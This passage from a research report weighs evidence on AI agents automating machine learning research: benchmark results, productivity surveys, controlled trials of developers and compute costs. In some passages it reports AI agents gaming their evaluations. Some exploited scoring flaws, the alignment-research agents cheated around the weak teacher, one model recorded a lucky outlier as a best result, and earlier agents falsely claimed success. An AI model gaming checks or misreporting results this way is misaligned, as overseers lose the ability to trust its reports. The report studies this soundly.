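Execution was the strongest part here but the main obstacle in ResearchGym. The models were newer, and improving a working program is easier than building an unfamiliar method. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) suggests a similar split in difficulty in more open projects. On 25 topics, its agents scored 0.94 for writing code, 0.56 for running experiments and 0.44 for analysing results. Human help raised the analysis score to 0.52 and hardly changed the other two.

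Li, Yang and colleagues also examined the best of each model's three attempts at every task, 252 solutions in total. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. Sixteen exploited a flaw in the scoring. Only three were new approaches, and these used familiar components in an unusual way. They came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which was among the highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted the solutions, and people checked only those it had labelled as new, so they could have missed a few new approaches.

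The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.24 in average score but only 0.12 when each model's best of three attempts was counted. A lab that can score results reliably could therefore partly make up for weaker reasoning with more compute, by running a weaker model several times and keeping the best result.

AI agents can improve many published methods without inventing new ones. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight agents that starts from a published AI paper, finds its code and data, reproduces the main result and then tries to beat it. One agent looks for invalid gains, such as those from leaked test data. The system improved on the methods of 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average, and took about five hours per paper. Some changes went beyond tuning and altered a model's structure or algorithm.

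The 105 papers are the successes from a pool already filtered for available code and affordable experiments. Averages of this kind can also depend on a few large gains. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved on published baselines by an average of 10.4% across 20 benchmarks, but the gains on two of them were 64.4% and 46.4%. Without those two, the average would be about 5.4%.

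*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026), a study from Nokia Bell Labs, compared agents with a human team on a real problem at the company, finding the documents that resolve a reported network fault. The agents' best system ranked a correct document first 34% of the time, compared with 38% for the team's best. The agents took 10 weeks and the team took 10 months.

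The human system used three techniques that the agents' best system lacked: combining several models, generating extra training data and re-ranking the search results. The instructions for the best run listed all three, but the agent tried none of them and instead tuned a single model very well. Stronger models made little difference. A single agent running the open model GPT-OSS 120B, with no information about the human system, did better than a team of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that had it. With so few runs, that ranking could easily be luck, but it suggests that a better model adds little if it searches the same narrow set of options.

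### Nine agents and one clear score

Anthropic's agents did much better on a problem from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as

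performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a lab could buy with cheap agents than of how well agents work per hour.

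People did a lot of preparation before the agents started. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, built the datasets, removed shortcuts from them and gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70% of the gap. But giving them a detailed workflow made them do worse.

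The agents still found ways to cheat. On maths problems, one ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, another ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but lowered performance in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

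Anthropic suggests that trying enough ideas might make up for weak research taste. This seems plausible where experiments take little time and compute and the score is reliable. Each training run in this project took less than two hours, and the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked.

Later work automates more of the preparation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four agents survey the literature. Five others, running Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours trying to fix a known problem in a model. A monitor has to approve their code before training starts, and a separate evaluator keeps the final test data hidden. The target and benchmarks still have to exist before the agents begin.

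### Which failures newer models still have

Two of these studies repeated their tests with other models. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, each in its developer's own agent software, with twice the time and money that GPT-5 had at first. The share of completed experiments rose from 26.5% to 43% and 63% respectively, but neither model beat the strongest baseline on any task. When Kirgis and colleagues switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. The agent's experiments were still too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

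Comparisons between the studies are less reliable because the projects differ, but some of the failures Trehan and Chopra saw have become rarer.

| Failure | Trehan and Chopra's agents | Opus 4.8 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems | Went back to outdated libraries | Solved all but one |
| False claims of success | Common | Withdrew claims that its tests did not support |
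| Lost instructions | Ignored settings in the plan | Ignored page limits and rules on exploration |
| Weak experiments | One seed, or a broken baseline | Small or artificial datasets |
| Response to difficulty | Replaced the method with a simpler one | Settled for a negative result |

The improvements are mostly in coding and honest reporting. Choosing a convincing experiment and knowing when to start again, both matters of research taste, remained hard. The more honest reporting also had a drawback, since Opus 4.8 gave up on promising ideas after weak tests.

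The evidence still comes from very few runs. Kirgis and colleagues had five, including the pilots. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), in which agents build new evaluations, covers nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but with only one three-hour project each.

Models also improve faster than anyone can grade their projects. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was about 2.7 times as efficient with experimental compute as Opus 4.8, so the newest models may choose experiments much better than the models that failed here. But TasteVal's standard tasks give agents a score to guide them, which the agents working on the two unpublished papers did not have.

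## What researchers report and what controlled trials measured

Most researchers use AI as an assistant rather than handing a whole project to an agent. The easiest way to find out how much it helps is to ask them, and several groups have done so in interviews and surveys. METR has also timed software developers working with and without AI, and found that they were bad at judging how much time it saved them.

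### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen and Forethought both interviewed researchers before the first reasoning models came out. Owen asked eight people how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. All eight expected it to automate mainly coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results, but they disagreed about how much. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate at least half of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

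The interviewees thought that ideation and analysis would be hard to automate because they require deep reasoning, open-ended planning and novelty. Four also raised the problem of reliability. If a model often makes mistakes, checking its work can use up the time the model saved. One person doubted that automating the code would help at all. They saw writing a new method by hand as part of the research, because the researcher needs to remember every decision when something later goes wrong.

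Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case, in which a company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while the supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking to apply to research. The interviewees guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

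The researchers expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones. A small experiment often takes longer to code than to run, while teams remove most bugs from a large one by testing it at a small scale first. The researchers disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One argued that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much they could improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could help a great deal.

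The interviewees were right that coding would come first, but most of those Owen interviewed underestimated the pace. By mid-2026, Anthropic's leadership estimated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. TasteVal's Coder, which turns a written description into a finished experiment, does roughly what Owen's two optimists expected by 2029. Models have also become good at choosing experiments sooner than the interviewees expected, at least where a clear score guides the search. Forethought's range of 2 to 20 is still untested because no lab has automated all of its research.

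### Having ideas and sorting them

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when coding agents were already in common use. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first become very good at coding and then gradually take on research itself.

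Eleven of the 25 researchers raised compute as a possible limit on automated research, and five raised data. Some of those who raised compute saw an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Compute also came up as a reason for labs to keep their best research models to themselves, since chips that serve customers can't be used for research. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

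Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Many described the missing ability as creativity. Two disagreed, arguing that a model can easily produce many ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might stay difficult because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, so they may be worst at recognising exceptions.

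Later tests of research ideas support the two dissenters. In the first study by Si and colleagues, a person picked better ideas from the agent's output than the agent did. In rTaste, a model's own ranking of its experiments worked about as well as taking the first one it wrote. A scientist at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that a model's ability to rank its own answers is an important threshold, and that once models pass it, human time will stop being one of the main constraints on progress.

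These interviews record opinions about what limits research, and the sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found seven participants by searching for publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through contacts and referrals. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The lab researchers had more experience with the newest models, but some interviewees pointed out that labs attract people who already believe in automated research, and that labs need to impress investors.

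### Speed and value

Five of Owen's eight interviewees suggested measuring how much more productive AI makes researchers, rather than what agents can do alone. This measure, called labour uplift, is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The result depends on whether one compares the time tasks take with and without AI (speed uplift) or the value of the finished work (value uplift).

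METR gives an example in which speed uplift and value uplift differ widely. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and the same website would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9x. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website adds little to the research, the value uplift is close to 1x.

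Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answer for speed was 3x. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. One question was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

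On one of the value questions, the median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on respondents' memory of a year earlier, so the apparent growth is less certain than if respondents had been surveyed each year.

METR found several reasons to think that people overestimate their uplift. It looked closely at seven respondents who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about METR's earlier trial. The sample also leans towards people interested in the subject. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part, and half the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

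### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, in one of Anthropic's several surveys of its own staff, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude for 60% of their work, most often to debug and to understand existing code, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Such tasks tend to be less valuable than the ones people would have done anyway, which is why AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of what people produce.

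| Survey | Respondents | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x productivity |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2.5x productivity on average, from 1.3x to 8x |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers at many organisations | 3x speed, 1.4x to 2x value |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff | About 4x productivity |

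Staff estimates rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months, but better reasoning is only one possible cause. The models also had new training and better tools, and employees had more practice directing agents. The company did not survey the same people each time, and a group of 16 can easily include a few unusually heavy users. The estimates also combine all stages of research, so they can't show whether ideation or analysis sped up as much as coding.

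The meaning of a 4x uplift is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well without its AI tools if every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour. The essay predicts that AI progress would be much faster if that were true, and calls for better estimates. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat below 4x. In the model's system card, it also estimates that the company's overall progress is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, partly because promising ideas still need compute to be tested at scale.

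The system card also reports that in their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees credited it with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, so it had contributed the coding and execution rather than the idea.

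Some of the failures staff reported were in analysis. After one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result even though the stable median in its notes was slower. In another session, a user had to catch four factual errors in a tutorial, and asking the model to check its facts did not remove them all.

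Records of work avoid some of the problems of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line of code written by an agent may be worth less than one written by a person. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. He calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

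A simple model shows how a gain in coding could spread to the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose that coding takes a fraction f of a researcher's time both before and after the change, and that each 1% increase in code raises research output by f%. If the researcher produces eight times as much code, then

researcher uplift = 8^f

The uplift is 2x if f is one third and 2.8x if f is one half. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the uplift falls to 1.6x and 2x respectively. The uplift therefore depends heavily on code quality, which a count of lines does not measure.

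METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. These figures measure speed rather than the value of the work, and they cover only tasks for which someone chose to use Claude Code, so a person's whole job would gain less.

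As agents do more of the work, checking what they produce takes up more of people's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents spend much of their time waiting for people, who cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

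Owen's interviewees raised a similar problem in 2024, warning that checking unreliable work could cancel out the time saved. Better reasoning could reduce this checking if people come to trust more of the output without reading it, a benefit that no coding benchmark measures. Faster output from a model that makes as many mistakes as before would only add to the work waiting to be checked.

### Timing developers with and without AI

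In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who uses AI or when, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each one.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters because every survey of uplift relies on the same kind of belief. Looking back at March 2025, METR's survey respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3x, close to what the developers in the trial had mistakenly believed at the time.

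Subtracting 40 points from every survey result would still be a mistake. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people, and this one was small. Developers may also judge a large speed-up more accurately than a small one, or may have learned from experience with AI tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

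| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

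An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose tasks of the kind this developer avoided make up a fifth of another developer's work, measured by how long it would take without AI. That developer withholds those tasks, on which AI saves 90% of the time, and submits only the rest, on which it saves 4%. Out of 100 hours of work without AI, the 80 hours of submitted tasks would fall to 76.8 and the 20 hours of withheld tasks would fall to 2. AI would save 21% of the developer's time, but the trial would measure a saving of only 4%.

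There is some evidence that AI would have sped up the withheld tasks more than those included in the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers could tell to some extent which tasks AI would help with, though even the 12% gain was far smaller than the gains people report in surveys.

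Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so the hours spent on each task overlap. Some participants said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. Comparing hours misses these differences. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

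METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models meaningfully speed up developers, but calls this trial design unreliable. The conclusion about speedup relies largely on what participants said, because the measurements alone are also consistent with no speedup. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably discourage even more of the keenest AI users from taking part.

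Both trials measured software work on existing projects, so they are evidence about coding, not about machine learning research as a whole. The models and the software around them both changed between the two trials, so the effect of better reasoning can't be separated from the effect of better tools.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's survey

Anthropic used its survey of 16 employees to estimate uplift and also, in a February 2026 risk report, to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The company relied mainly on the survey for this judgment because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's formal tests. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

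METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the wording of that question. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw almost no chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. The survey's title and introduction stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a certain risk level. A heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged staff to answer that the model lacked them.

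Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought that following up only with those five could bias the result. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

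METR also doubted that employees could give well-calibrated answers, citing its own trial, which suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey's leading wording and selective follow-up would instead make the model seem less capable. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large they are, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

Another objection, about what Anthropic was trying to rule out, is that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers altogether. A survey that asks only about replacing a whole researcher would miss this. METR gives the example of a lab in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction.

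METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based that view on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to clarify that one respondent had not answered directly. Anthropic accepted part of the general point about uplift, saying that the 4x figure for Mythos Preview was probably too high and citing METR's research.

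Anthropic judged whether Mythos Preview could replace researchers from its experience of using the model every day, and no longer relied mainly on a staff survey. It also published examples of the model's mistakes. This approach avoids badly worded survey questions, but a company's general impression is even harder for outsiders to check than a survey. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to show others the basis for such a judgement.

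METR recommends that labs use larger samples, ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may see the effect on a whole team more clearly than its members do. METR assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 using staff surveys, about 15 interviews, and internal records (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

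Scientists outside machine learning report smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing about 47 hours' worth of work, an uplift of roughly 1.2x. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up computational work and moves the bottleneck to physical experiments and checking. The scientists also reported spending a lot of time verifying AI's output and leaning towards safer research questions.

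These are self-reports too, and Google, which sells AI models, led the study. Many of the scientists also depend on laboratory work that language models can't do. In machine learning, an agent can launch an experiment as soon as someone has the idea, so a backlog builds up only when there are too few chips to run everything worth trying.

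## How much experiments cost in compute and time

The compute and time that experiments take determine whether a lab has enough chips to run everything worth trying. Labs rarely publish these figures, but leaked budgets, stock market filings and the logs of two open projects all show that the final training runs of released models use only a small part of research compute.

### Where research compute goes

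Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, put that year's compute spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for running finished models. They also listed $1 billion for research, which OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and added this to the training figure because OpenAI has not explained how it separates the two.

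Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle of these ranges,

cost ≈ 70,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $400 million

The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The other 90% paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

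Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. To find the cost of each released model's final run, they used

cost = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, which they put at 15–35% for most training. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and matched each period's spending with models released about three months later.

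Two open projects kept detailed logs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of Moshi, a speech model that the lab Kyutai developed over nine months.

| Developer or project | Final runs as a share of research compute | Basis |
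|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of spending | Reported budget, estimated run costs |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% of spending | Company filing, estimated run costs |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% of spending | Company filing, estimated run costs |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% of chip-hours | Logs |
| Moshi | Under 4% of chip-hours | Logs |

The company figures are rough. Hailuo 02, a single MiniMax model, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. The Olmo 3 figure leaves out 4.9 million chip-hours of synthetic data generation on another type of chip. But these errors would have to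 be very large to make final runs the main cost.

Experiments seem to take a larger share of compute when the work is more novel or complex. The fairly standard language model inside Moshi took 6.5 times as much compute as its final run, while the system's more original speech model took about 40 times as much. Development used only about half of the compute in an earlier Olmo project, but 82% in Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to Olmo 3's extra training stages, each of which has its own settings and data to test. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training and 97.5% for mid-training, a later stage in which researchers try out different mixtures of data.

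### Agents take a growing share

Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share itself. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect experiments, or from 0.2% to 20%, which would take up a fifth of the research chips. OpenAI also cautioned that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

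According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing about $150 a day in June, and guesses that the increase began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent an H100 for 300 hours, though the tokens probably cost OpenAI less than it charges customers.

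These figures do not show how much of a lab's research budget goes to agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues looked for data on this for *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and found none.

So far, agents do not seem to have crowded out experiments at OpenAI. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI also had many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

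### Why some experiments have to be large

Labs could run far more experiments if small models always predicted how large ones behave. One well-known failure concerns how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that distort results mainly in small models, such as how to count a model's parameters (its adjustable weights). In the meantime, developers had trained several large models on too little text.

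Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how much of past progress depends on scale. They began with an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 older models. That estimate implied that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for these gains in small models. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. They measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9x. The total stayed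 under 100x even when they included other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap between them grew. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, so that it equals a/C^α for compute C. The efficiency gain from switching designs is then

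gain = k · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant and the two exponents describe how fast each design improves. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For example, if the exponent in the formula were 0.25, then 10,000 times as much compute would make the gain ten times as large.

The transformer's advantage did grow, from about 8x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. In contrast, transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 got better at nearly the same rate, so those improvements helped about equally at every size tested. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models gave these gains:

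| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other improvements covered | 2.6x | No |
| Total | 3,360x | |

On a logarithmic scale, on which successive gains add up, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is very long, since a 2023 model uses about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fit. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the multipliers were sensitive to it, but the two changes still made up most of the gain. Tuning is another weakness, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers, and an LSTM with better settings might have closed part of the gap. The total is also lower than 22,000x by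 a factor of 6.5, which better data or improvements outside the study could explain.

Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from running an old invention with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training budgets increase, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so there is no progress relative to that baseline.

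Better reasoning might help researchers guess which gains will grow with scale, but someone would still have to check in large runs.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss the reply that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different methods and found more improvements for small models. This is a good reason not to conclude that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The gains of under 100x at small scale may understate what was possible, because the most ambitious research at the time was aimed at large scale. But even if the reply is right, testing large-scale methods still takes just as much compute.

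### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips can shorten a set of experiments only up to a point. On twelve machines, the twelve runs in the first section's sparse-attention project would take eight hours instead of four days. A hundred machines would be no faster if each run uses one machine. A run can often be spread over more chips, but each update to the model's weights starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must happen in order. If a training run takes as long as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, a lab can complete only two to four a year, one after another.

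Reinforcement learning adds another delay, which is waiting for the model to generate text. During this stage of training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, some chips generated attempts at problems while others used those attempts to update the model. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a model has to write each token before it can start the next. As a result, the chips doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time, even after engineers had let the two processes overlap. This makes teaching models to reason slow and expensive. At the larger of the two model sizes, the later training stages used 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version as for the ordinary version.

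Researchers also have to wait for an experiment to finish when the design of the next one depends on its result. If each experiment takes three weeks, a team can complete about 17 rounds in a year, however many agents it adds. Better reasoning can help the team learn more from each result and reach an answer in fewer rounds.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay for Epoch AI, builds a broader argument on this limit. Most economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that

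useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that can work in parallel)

The second quantity depends partly on how long experiments take and partly on coordination. A million agents are useful only if they try different things and learn from one another's results, but copies of one model tend to share biases. Anthropic's nine agents, for example, soon converged on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points. But agents can share code and complete experiment logs instantly, which should make them easier to coordinate than people.

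Better tools can also increase the amount of work that can usefully run in parallel. If that amount grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, Trammell's limit makes no difference. If it grows more slowly, progress could still accelerate, but later or less sharply. In the worst case, automation would raise the rate of progress once, and the rate would not keep rising. Trammell thinks automating research would probably still lead to an explosion in technology, and presents the limit mainly as a reason to doubt forecasts of when it would happen.

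Trammell has no measurements of the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and notes that hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI has published a much simpler comparison, in which four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol scored two to three percentage points higher than one copy on three benchmarks, covering web research, security and work in a computer terminal, and produced strong results sooner. None of these tasks requires long experiments, so machine learning research could benefit less from extra agents.

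### Making a fixed budget go further

The best measurement of how much experimental compute better decisions can save is TasteVal's 2.3x multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5. This figure combines several ways of saving compute, and there is less evidence on each one separately.

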